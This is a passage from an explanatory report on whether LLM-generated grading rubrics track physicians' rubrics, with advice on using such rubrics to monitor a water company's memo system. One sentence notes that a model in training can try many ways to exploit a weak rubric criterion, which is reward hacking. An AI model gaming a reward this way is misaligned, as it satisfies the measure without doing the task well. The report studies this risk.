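| Pass the physicians' rubric | It showed a clear gain only on Qwen3.8-27B's rubrics |

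Lowering an answer's score on one rubric usually lowered its score on the other, but raising it on one did not reliably raise it on the other. The usual ways of comparing rubrics had not revealed this difference, and by those measures all three models' rubrics looked moderately good.

Part of the difference may come from how much content the edits removed. Edits meant to fail a whole rubric cut answers to between 42 and 62 percent of their original length on average, which would lower the score on almost any sensible rubric. However, the pattern also appeared when the model edited for one criterion at a time, which shortened answers edited to fail by only about 8 percent. In that case, fixing a missed criterion in a generated rubric left the score on the physicians' rubric unchanged 82 to 87 percent of the time, while breaking a met criterion left it unchanged 47 to 57 percent of the time.

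A good answer probably already meets the obvious criteria that most rubrics share, such as telling a patient with chest pain to get urgent help. It may still lack a specific warning that a physician would include but a language model would leave out. Consistent with this, the generated criteria that the answers met were more similar to the physicians' criteria than the generated criteria that the answers missed were.

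Yoshida and colleagues got a more encouraging result when they had a model revise documents using the rubrics learned from comments. After three rounds, the documents met an average of 4.30 more criteria in the reference rubrics, compared with 3.41 more when the model revised them without a rubric. But the original documents were deliberately poor, so they had many obvious faults to fix. The learned rubrics also came from comments based on the same reference rubrics, so revisions that followed them were more likely to meet the reference criteria.

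For the water company, a generated rubric is therefore more useful for detecting when memos get worse than for tuning the system. A drop in scores after a software update probably means the memos have become worse, and the team should investigate. If scores rise after developers have tuned the system to the rubric, hydrologists need to confirm that the memos are better. They could rate old and new memos without knowing which is which, or write a separate rubric that the developers do not use for tuning. If the developers start using that second rubric to choose between versions, they are tuning to it too, and the hydrologists will need a new test.

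The study used edited answers as a stand-in for training a model on the rubrics. Actual training could work better than these edits if it taught the model general habits, such as asking about allergies before suggesting a drug, but it could also work worse because a model in training can try many more ways to exploit a weak criterion. Lee and colleagues have not tested their finance rubrics as training rewards, and Roy and colleagues leave that test of their repaired rubrics to future work.
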